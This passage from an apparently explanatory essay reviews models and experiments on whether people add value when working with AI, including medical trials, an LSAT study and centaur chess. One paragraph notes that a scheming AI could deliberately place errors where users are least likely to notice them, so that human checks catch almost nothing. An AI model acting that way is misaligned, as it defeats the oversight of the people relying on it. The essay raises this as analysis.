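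To measure overlap, the model treats knowledge as a large collection of small clues about some quantity. The person and the AI have each seen some of the clues, and each reports the average of the ones they have seen. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person has also seen. If a better AI draws more clues from the same pool, λ stays about the same as the AI improves. It then depends on the field, and is high where the person and the AI read the same scan and low where the person learns a lot by talking to the patient.

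Suppose the person's clues are worth as much as what everyone knew beforehand, and call each amount 1. Let a be the strength of the AI's clues on the same scale. A person who neglects correlation will then have an average squared error of

1/S + 2λa/S², where S = 2 + a

The first part is the error they would have if the AI's clues really were all new. The second is the error added by the overlap, which comes partly from counting the shared clues twice. The table gives the results for an overlap of 60%, on a scale where someone with no clues has an error of 1. The ideal user in the last column knows about the overlap and allows for it.

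| AI's strength (a) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Ideal user with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes the ordinary user slightly worse. With the middling one, the pair does better than either would alone, which is called complementarity. The strong one does better without the user. Amin and colleagues find this sequence whenever the overlap between the AI's clues and the user's is moderate. If less than half of the AI's clues are shared, even a weak AI helps, and complementarity lasts until the AI is strong enough to do better alone. If the overlap is very high, above 75% with the amounts used here, the pair is never best, and the AI should take over as soon as it is better than the person.

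In all three patterns, the AI alone eventually performs best, and Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable if AI improves but people don't get better at using it. The AI pulls ahead because the person has less and less information that it lacks, but keeps counting the shared clues twice. An ideal user never does worse than the AI, so in this model people do worse than the AI alone only when they misuse it.

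Better training for users would help with the weaker AIs in the table but would achieve very little with the strongest one. There, the ideal user's error is 0.397, against 0.400 for the AI alone, because the AI has seen nine-tenths of the person's clues. The ordinary user could also get nearly all of the benefit of training by copying the AI, though the model does not allow this. At a slightly higher strength, about 1.67, the AI would have seen all of the person's clues, and even the ideal user could add nothing.

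Automation is also not inevitable if there are things the AI cannot find out. Suppose that seven-tenths of the person's clues are unavailable to the AI, such as what a patient says in confidence, and that the AI can draw on only as many clues as the person has. Even after using all its clues, the AI alone has an error of 0.50, the same as the person's. Together they reach 0.40, even if the person ignores the overlap between their clues. The AI would have to be more than twice as strong to do better alone, and it has no more clues to use. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that new sensors or kinds of data could add to the clues available to the AI. How long people can contribute therefore depends at least as much on whether they keep knowing things the AI does not as on how well they learn to use it.

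### Why good judgment of one's own confidence is not enough

When two partners disagree, following the more confident one can give worse results than relying on the less accurate partner alone, even if both are calibrated. A partner is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% chance of "yes" really are "yes". *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated partners' probabilities into a yes or a no will do worse than the less accurate partner in some situations, unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner.

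Ten invented cases are enough to show how this can happen.

| Number of cases | Person's chance of "yes" | Tool's chance of "yes" | True answers | More confident partner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 80% | All yes | Yes |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 yes, 2 no | No |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | No | Yes |
| 1 | 40% | 80% | No | Yes |

A person and a tool each estimate the probability that the answer is "yes" for the same ten questions. Each says 80% five times, and the answer is "yes" in four of those cases. Each says 40% the other five times, and the answer is "yes" in two. Both are therefore perfectly calibrated, and each gets seven out of ten right alone. Following the more confident partner gets only six right, because they disagree twice and the more confident one is wrong both times. Averaging their probabilities gives 60% in those two cases, which leads to the same mistakes.

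Somebody with a record of many such cases could notice that the answer is "no" whenever the partners disagree, and would then get eight out of ten right. But the same rule would fail badly in some other settings. Knowing how reliable each partner is overall is not enough to work out how reliable each is when they disagree, which takes data on both partners together. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either such data or independent errors, and nobody can generally ensure that a person and an AI err independently.

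The theorem concerns guarantees and does not show that combining answers usually fails, and in some fields combining them works. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports that teams of people and language models beat either partner alone on two forecasting benchmarks, where confidence was well calibrated and the partners made different errors. Its authors expect the benefit to shrink if models keep improving, since a vastly superior teammate may leave people little to add.

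The theorem has one exception. A calibrated partner who is completely certain is never wrong, so it is always safe to follow them. One partner can therefore make all the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. In the override formula, f is then zero, so even a small c helps. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the cases in which the other partner disagrees may be exactly the 5% in which the confident one is wrong. People's feeling of certainty is not calibrated in this way, so a user who overrides a tool only when certain will still spoil some right answers. But correcting only obvious errors is good practical advice for anyone with a much stronger tool, in cases like the blood samples.

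### What the models leave out

These models mostly give both partners the same question and then choose between their answers or blend them. Real partners can also talk, and may reach an answer that neither had at first. A doctor might mention that a patient has just been abroad, and the AI might then suggest a disease that neither had considered. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, shows that a rule that always picks one partner's answer can at best match the score of someone who always knows which partner to believe, which was 97 in the first example. A higher score requires answers that neither partner gave. When the answers are numbers, averaging can produce them. If a person guesses that a tower is 80 metres high, a tool says 100 and the truth is 90, the average is exactly right.

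*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) formally models a conversation in which a person and an AI take turns stating a prediction and revising it in light of the other's. If each remains calibrated given what the other has just said, they will come to agree closely in most cases, and the final prediction will on average be more accurate than either's first one. The proof guarantees that they come within 0.1 of each other in 90% of cases after at most 1,000 rounds, though it may take far fewer. Staying calibrated is demanding for the person, since counting shared evidence twice would break the condition. But the result shows that talking with a less accurate partner can improve a more accurate one's predictions, without anyone having to decide in advance whom to believe.

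The models also leave out division of labour, such as that between a student and a calculator. A generally stronger tool is better than the person at every part of the work, so the only reason left to give the person a part is that the tool's time is scarce. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still leaves the letters to him for the same reason. This reason weakens if more copies of the tool are cheap to run.

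Finally, the models take the goal as given. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues argue that people will always have something to add about the goal, because humans are by definition more accurate about what humans prefer. A tool can't make this private information redundant just by being more intelligent, although it might well learn to predict which of two holidays a person would enjoy more. But people are more accurate by definition only about what they want, not about whether a complicated plan will achieve it.

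Jain and colleagues also mention that more capable AI systems might scheme and sabotage human checks. The override formula assumes that the tool's errors are unintentional and occur whether or not the user is likely to notice them. A tool working against its user would deliberately make errors where the user was least able to notice them. For those errors, c would be close to zero, however many ordinary mistakes the user had caught before.

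## Controlled experiments in which the AI was better than its user

People who get advice from a more accurate AI usually do better than they would alone, but worse than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this pattern by pooling experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

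The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the share of images people classified correctly or the quality of a text. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary:

g = (M₁ − M₂)/s × (1 − 3/(4N − 9))

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation within the groups and N is the total number of people. The last factor corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. It lowers the result by about 2% with 40 people and hardly at all with 400. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of about 5 points.

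Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI beat people alone by a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the pair did worse on average than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the pair did better or worse in this second comparison depended on which partner was better alone.

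| Better partner when alone | Pair compared with that partner (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

When the AI was better than its user, people scored much higher with its help than without it (g = 0.74), but still well below the AI alone.

Two experiments by the same team illustrate the difference. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI's answer over their own. Assuming independent errors, the override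 formula implies that the people judging reviews would have had to be about 2.2 times as likely to override the AI when it was wrong as when it was right to match its accuracy.

The kind of task also mattered. About 85% of the comparisons involved decisions among fixed options, and only about 10% involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone on decisions (g = −0.27) and apparently a little better on creation (g = 0.19). The result for creation could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. The AI systems of those years may also have written rather badly on their own, which would have made the human the better partner in many of the creative experiments.

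On average, people did not use an AI's advice measurably better when it came with an explanation or a statement of how confident the AI was, though designers of such systems have often hoped they would.

### Objections to the average

In the *Peer Review Information* published by Nature Human Behaviour, one referee argued that average scores don't capture the main reason for keeping people involved in high-stakes work. An algorithm may beat radiologists on average and still make a rare, disastrous error that a radiologist would catch, and in software even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a system. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that account for how much harm each kind of error does.

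This is a good reason not to judge a pair by its average alone. But the argument holds only if people catch the rare errors, and we can't tell from the pooled averages whether they do. People who are rarely needed may also stop checking, as the good writers with the spelling checker seem to have done.

Another referee objected to the word "synergy" for cases where a strong AI improves a weaker person's performance. The referee wrote that Google, Word and nearly every computer tool since Licklider do the same, and suggested "augmentation" instead. Vaccaro and colleagues adopted the term.

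The gain of 0.64 over people alone is probably somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies reporting such gains. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner, but that comparison may be slightly too harsh on the pair, because the higher of two imprecisely measured scores tends to be an overestimate. The results also varied greatly, and only about 2% of that variation came from sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

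*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also points out that most of these experiments came before the leading language models and often used simple classifiers, which give a label and can't discuss it. In the same team's 2026 analysis of generative AI, described earlier, pairs still fell short of the better partner by 0.35, even though people can question such systems.

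### Doctors with a language model

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their usual reference works and search engines, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The graders did not know which doctors had used GPT-4.

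The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. By these medians, handing it the whole job would have raised scores by 18 points, while letting doctors use it raised them by 2.

The 92% comes from only three runs on the six cases, using instructions the researchers had refined. The confidence interval for the model's lead over doctors working without it is wide, from 2 to 30 points. The scoring also rewarded complete written answers, which a language model produces easily and a hurried doctor may not. Clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the relevant facts, which is a large part of diagnosis. Goh and colleagues warn against taking the result as a reason to let GPT-4 diagnose patients without a doctor.

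The doctors gained little from a tool that did so well, perhaps because they asked it poor questions, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

Later trials tested ways to help doctors benefit more from the model. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians worked with a version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis and then described where its opinion and the clinician's agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. The new design therefore closed about half to two-thirds of the gap between those two scores, but there is no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's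 score.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a second trial by the same team, tested 92 doctors on five cases. They had to decide what to do for each patient, and such decisions often have no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

The form of the advice can matter a good deal, even though there was no average effect in the older experiments. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors diagnosed radiology cases with different kinds of output from the same model. Compared with doctors who had no AI, those who saw its ordinary answer did 5 points better and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses did 2.5 points better, though either difference could be due to chance. Doctors who saw its reasoning step by step did about 12 points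 better. Perhaps they could follow the argument and notice its errors, or perhaps they accepted its conclusion more often, which would also raise their scores if the model was usually right.

The largest gains go to people who know least. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 students diagnosed cases of rheumatic disease. Students with a language model named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were.

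If a tool brings everyone to about the same score, most of that score presumably comes from the tool. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, specialists in blood diseases did better than less experienced doctors at first, but the researchers could no longer detect a difference once everyone had seen a model's suggestions. The study had seven doctors at each level of experience and five cases, so it could have missed a fairly large difference.

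Experience still mattered in another study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*. After seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, less senior doctors improved their diagnostic accuracy from 42% to 69% and senior doctors improved theirs from 59% to 83%, so the gap between them narrowed only slightly. The study had no control group, and the doctors saw the same 40 cases twice, so some of the gain may have come from the second look. Still, the senior doctors evidently knew things that helped them use the suggestions.

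How long such knowledge remains useful depends on the model. *HealthBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of 5,000 conversations about health, with criteria written by doctors for judging the replies. OpenAI also asked doctors to write the best replies they could. Those who started from replies by its September 2024 models improved on them, but those who started from replies by its April 2025 models did not. Doctors who wrote without any AI scored lower than either group. Doctors aren't trained to write long replies to chat messages, so these scores are weak evidence of their skill with patients. But both groups that started from AI replies were doctors doing the same kind of task, and their contribution disappeared after seven months of progress in the models.

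### Members of the public and novices

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested people without medical training, who may be less able than doctors to tell a language model what matters about a case. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor within a few days. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

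When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and were right about what to do next in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and were right about what to do next in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The conversations suggest two reasons the model's advantage was lost. Many people left out important symptoms, so the model had less information than in the direct test. When it did mention the right condition, it often listed several others too, and people failed to pick out the right one. A better model could help with both problems by asking for the missing symptoms and giving one clear answer, but the user would then contribute even less of the judgment.

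*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make it easier for untrained people to misuse biology. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex laboratory work, and they answered difficult questions or did tasks on a computer. Participants who could consult several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets of questions for which the study had expert scores.

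This is one of the largest gains from a tool in any of these experiments, but it still fits the pattern, because the models alone often outscored the novices who used them. They did so even though the novices could compare several models' answers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not getting the best results they could from the models.

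The results probably differ from those of the medical advice study because of what the user had to supply. The biology questions came in writing with the necessary details, so a novice could pass them straight to a model, whereas the people seeking medical advice had to decide which symptoms to mention. The user has to supply even more when the task includes physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a longer randomised trial in a real laboratory, where the models helped novices less than the models' scores on written tests would suggest.

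### A reasoning test taken with ChatGPT

The experiment in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) is the closest AI counterpart to an IQ test taken with a computer. In it, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. For one question, they read an argument about whether people can fool a lie detector and had to work out what its author implied. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was open beside the questions, and participants had to send it at least one message about each. They could copy the question with a button.

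People using ChatGPT answered an average of 12.98 questions correctly. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, and 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.45. ChatGPT alone therefore outscored unaided people by 4.2 questions, while the people using it outscored them by about 3.5, or 0.7 less. The two groups of people came from different studies, so the comparison is not randomised. Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, which had 452 people and its own group without AI.

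Of the 246 participants, 136 scored above ChatGPT's average. This doesn't necessarily show complementarity, because ChatGPT's score varies between runs, so a person who copied every answer could also score above its average. All 136 scored 14, 15 or 16. If unaided people's scores follow a bell curve, about 6 in a group of 246 would have scored 17 or more. ChatGPT seems to have raised the weaker participants' scores a lot without helping anyone to an outstanding score, and it may have held back a few of the strongest.

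Participants also overestimated their scores. On average they thought they had got 16.5 questions right, 3.5 more than they had. They were only slightly more confident in their right answers (82 on a scale of 100) than in their wrong ones (77). Choosing between a right and a wrong answer from the same person by picking the one they were more confident in would give the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. People with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others. They may have been better at using ChatGPT in some respects, but they did not score higher.

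A person who is nearly as confident in ChatGPT's wrong answers as in its right ones will override it more or less at random. Participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 right, which was too high, but they were correct that it would have beaten the score they got with it. Aalto University's account of its research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes the problem partly to people stopping after a single prompt.

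Models newer than ChatGPT do much better on the LSAT. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a language model answered every question correctly on an official test. A user can't improve on a perfect score, so complementarity is impossible on that test.

### A case in which the pair did better

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found clear complementarity in a game about managing a shop's stock. Players decided how many units of a product to order in each round. Ordering too few lost sales, and ordering too many added storage costs. Orders took time to arrive and sometimes never did.

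The researchers compared three ways of deciding. In the first, students decided after receiving advice from a standard ordering formula. In the second, a language model received the formula's advice and decided without a human. In the third, students decided after seeing the formula's advice and the model's, along with the model's reasons. Each of the 69 students played up to three games under different conditions, assigned at random.

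On a common scale, students with the language model scored 0.534, the model alone scored 0.484, and students without it scored 0.466. Students with the model therefore scored about 10% higher than the model alone, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

An average like this could mislead. If weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, the group's average could beat both the AI and the unaided players, even though nobody did better than they or the AI would have done alone. Baek and colleagues could not check this directly, because no student played the same game both with and without the language model. But they proved that the two groups' scores can be used to calculate a minimum for the share of people who really gained. For example, if 70% of people would get half marks or less from the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 40% do when they work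 together, then at least 30% must have done better together. In the three games, the minimum was 60%, 30% and 36%.

The students were good at noticing what the model had missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as stock on its way. The model sometimes missed this and ordered too little, and the students ordered more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand, and in a game about blazers they ordered less in summer and more as autumn approached. The model could also reason in these ways, but it didn't always do so at the same moments as the students.

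This result fits the theory, since the students and the AI were about equally good (0.466 and 0.484) and made different mistakes. The "human alone" also had advice from a formula, so a person with no tools would probably score lower. Some of the models the researchers studied were fast, cheap ones such as Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger model would presumably detect missing deliveries more often, leaving the students less to correct. The experiment therefore shows that complementarity is possible when the tool is slightly better than its user and the task lets people see the results of earlier decisions and respond to them.

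### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

People can lose part of an AI's advantage by accepting its wrong answers (over-reliance) or rejecting its right ones (under-reliance). Experiments can measure the two separately if the AI makes enough mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people visual puzzles and LSAT questions with AI advice that was right exactly 60% of the time, and recorded how often they agreed with the right advice and how often they recovered from the wrong advice. Each person answered ten LSAT questions, so if the AI had been right 99% of the time, about nine in ten participants would have seen no mistakes. Much of what researchers know about reliance therefore comes from AI that is wrong more often than the best current systems would be on the same questions.

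Campagner and colleagues analysed seven sets of medical decisions in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then decided again. The first three columns of figures below give the share of right answers. The last two come from the researchers' counts of who was right at each stage. An override is a case in which the doctor kept an answer that the AI disagreed with. A rejected correction is a case in which the doctor was wrong at first and stayed wrong after seeing the AI's right answer.

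| What the doctors judged | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right | AI's corrections rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bleeding in the gut (video) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% | 63% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 59% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% | 84% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel (video) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% | 66% |
| Ulcerative colitis (video) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% | 66% |
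| Growths in the large bowel (video) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% | 23% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% | 19% |

In the four sets where the AI was better than the doctors, doctors using the AI scored higher than doctors alone but lower than the AI alone. In the three where the doctors were better, if only slightly, doctors using the AI beat both. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the AI is the better partner and the doctor never changes an answer they both gave, the pair beats the AI if and only if more than half of the doctor's overrides are right. This is because, compared with copying the AI, each right override gains one correct answer and each wrong one loses one. In the four sets where the AI was better, fewer than half of the overrides were right.

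Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", but their counts fit under-reliance on the AI better than their suggestion that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. In those four sets, doctors who were right at first gave in to a wrong AI only 9% to 15% of the time. When the doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its correction 59% to 84% of the time. The radiologists looking at knee scans kept 238 of the 284 wrong answers that the AI could have corrected.

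These doctors had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Five of the seven sets also used a simulated AI, which may make different mistakes from a real one. But relying too little on the AI could also explain why the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial scored almost the same with GPT-4 as without it. People with the spelling checker relied on it too much, so there is no general rule that people trust machines too much or too little.

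If the doctors in the first four rows had trusted the AI more in every case, their scores would have been closer to the AI's but, by the override formula, no higher.

### What short experiments leave open

Most of these participants had little practice with the tool, and many never learned which of its answers were wrong. A doctor who used the same model every day for a year, and found out what happened to each patient, might learn where it tends to fail. There is little evidence on this. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors who already used the model more than once a month scored 5 points higher with it than similar doctors without it, while less frequent users gained nothing. But the 95% confidence interval for the frequent users runs from 7 points worse to 16 points better, so the difference may be due to chance. In the laboratory trial with novices, participants had four hours of training,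 and some then hardly used the models. The researchers think that using them well may take more practice. But what people learn about one model's weaknesses may not apply to the model that replaces it.

Experimenters have also seldom divided the work between the person and the AI. In nearly all of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, both answered the whole question and the person then chose. Only three experiments assigned them different parts in advance. On average, the pairs in those three did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so it would take many more such experiments to find out whether dividing the work helps.

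These experiments provide the least evidence about tools far more intelligent than their users. Researchers need to know the right answers in order to score responses, so they mostly use questions that some human expert has already answered. The AI was therefore better than the participants but rarely gave answers that no human could check. Experiments on supervising AI face the same difficulty but use their own methods to get around it. The AI that participants used was also trying to answer correctly, one question at a time, whereas an agent may take thousands of steps before anyone looks at the result.

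Another condition in the inventory experiment was closer to supervising an agent. The language model placed all the orders itself, and every four rounds the students could give it written advice about strategy. They could see the same information as the students who made the final decisions, but the score was only 0.464, slightly lower than the model earned with no human involved. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model, or a better way of turning people's advice into orders, might change this. With a stronger model, however, researchers would again need to ask how much of the improvement came from the advice.

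## Chess and Go: what happened after the machine overtook the player

Chess has the longest record of people working with a tool that is better than they are at the whole task. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov wrote that a $50 program for a home PC could by then crush most grandmasters. Between those years, tournaments let people and chess programs, called engines, play as teams against other teams and against engines alone. The results come fairly close to comparing J with T, though nobody controlled who had which computer.

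In 1998, Kasparov tried out his idea in León, Spain, in a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each player had a PC running an engine. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He thought the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating by catching both players' tactical blunders. Six games prove little, but language models seem to have had the same levelling effect on the doctors who got similar scores when using them despite differing in experience.

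### The freestyle tournaments

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mix of people and engines, and seven more followed by 2008. Players called a team of human and engine a centaur. In the first tournament, both entries by the chess supercomputer Hydra failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The last remaining engine without human help then lost badly to a grandmaster using a weaker machine.

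The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who entered as ZackS and used three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their chess ratings as 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were about 1,000 points stronger. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent should on average score

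1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

of the points, counting a draw as half. For a gap of 1,000 this is 0.3%. In the final, ZackS beat a Russian grandmaster, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5.

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer possible moves, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each player then explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones on several engines. They had learned how each engine evaluated certain kinds of position, and they knew that every engine could miss anything beyond its search depth. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of games against other people's engines. In that game, they once rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first, because another fitted their plan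 better.

Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The first comparison is a claim that human and machine complement each other. The second compares two human-machine teams, so it concerns how well people use engines and does not show whether such a team beats an engine playing alone.

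One tournament is weak evidence for this. Two years later, an entry still called ZackS finished 54th of 112 in the qualifying stage of the sixth event. There is better evidence that strong players did not necessarily make strong centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared the same people's results in human and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between them.

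The engines were also catching up. *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reports that a team running Hydra won and that the engine Rybka, playing unassisted, came third. Each player had 45 minutes plus five seconds a move. The organisers planned to return to an hour plus 15 seconds for the next event so that people could play "a more constructive role".

By June 2007, an engine running on 32 processors with no human help came first in the qualifying stage. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the 112 participants let their engines play automatically, as did five of the ten qualifiers, so engines alone qualified about as often as centaurs. One of the five centaurs who qualified had time to take part in only two of his games. Some engine-only players may have made up for having no human by using better hardware,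 as the leader presumably did. Centaurs still won the finals, though, and Shoresh and Loewenstein note that they took first place in all eight tournaments.

### Judging the moves instead of the results

Tournament results depend partly on luck and hardware, so Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, looked at the quality of the moves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013), he used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to examine 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines playing alone between 2005 and 2008. Each performance consisted of at least 100 moves by one entrant in an event or part of a long match.

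Regan first measured how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish. On this measure, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They would have taken about half of the top places if people had made no difference.

Regan also measured average error, which is how much worse a player's moves were than Stockfish's choices, according to Stockfish's evaluations. These evaluations are in units of pawns, so a move that turns an even position into one half a pawn worse has an error of 0.5. He calculated both a raw average and one that scaled down errors in positions where one side was already well ahead, because players tend to make bigger errors there. The freestyle teams did slightly worse than the engines on both measures.

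Agreement with Stockfish and average error can rank players differently. In an invented example, a centaur agrees with Stockfish on 60 of 100 moves and loses an average of 0.10 pawns on the other 40. An engine agrees on 55 and loses an average of 0.07 pawns on the other 45. The centaur agrees more often, but its average error is larger, at 0.040 pawns a move against the engine's 0.032. Since one large mistake can lose a game, average error is probably the better guide to strength.

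The comparison could be biased in either direction. An earlier version of Regan's study used Rybka 3 as the judge, and many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves might have matched Rybka 3's for that reason alone. Using Stockfish 4 as the judge largely avoids this problem. But a team that compares several engines and plays the move most of them like will probably agree with any other good engine, whether or not the humans add any insight. On the other hand, the engines with the lowest errors came mostly from test matches with more thinking time. Those matches allowed three hours for the first 60 moves, while the freestyle teams had between 50 minutes and two hours, depending on the event.

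Stockfish took under 20 seconds on most moves, far less than the players, so it must sometimes have marked a good move as an error. Regan argues that this kind of analysis can still measure the general level of play. His data make it likely that freestyle teams played differently from engines alone, but do not show whether the teams played better.

### When people stopped adding value

The economist Tyler Cowen had used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work. In *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that the advantage of centaurs might be about to disappear. He listed four things a person could do for an engine: point its search towards the better lines, notice where engines disagreed and have them look deeper there, manage the clock, and set traps for the opponent's prepared openings. He thought better engines had made all but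 the second harder to exploit. Even with the second, people had to look deeper to find a serious disagreement, and it was harder to tell which engine to trust when both were nearly perfect.

How much people could add to an engine's play also depended on the time allowed. In games of thirty or sixty seconds, they had added nothing for some time. In ninety-minute games, the best centaurs (people playing with engines) were better than engines alone in 2008, but by 2013 some players doubted that they still were. When each move could take a day, people apparently still helped. Cowen took most of this from forum discussions among Rybka users and said it needed systematic testing. In 2017, an engine playing alone won a large freestyle tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third.

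In *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), Cowen recalled that the person's job had mostly been to choose which engine to follow when the engines disagreed. He wrote that engines had for years been too strong for this to make sense. New engines that worked on very different principles had since made the choice worthwhile again, he said, but a program now made it. Tom Zahavy and his colleagues at DeepMind had combined up to ten systems, each trained for a different strategy. Together, the systems played better than DeepMind's AlphaZero alone and were better at puzzles that ordinary engines misjudge. Combining different players could therefore still improve on one very strong player, but the combination no longer needed a human.

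### The case from correspondence chess

People who think humans still add something usually point to correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines. No computer can examine every way a chess game could continue, so a person might help by choosing which openings and plans the computer should spend hours analysing.

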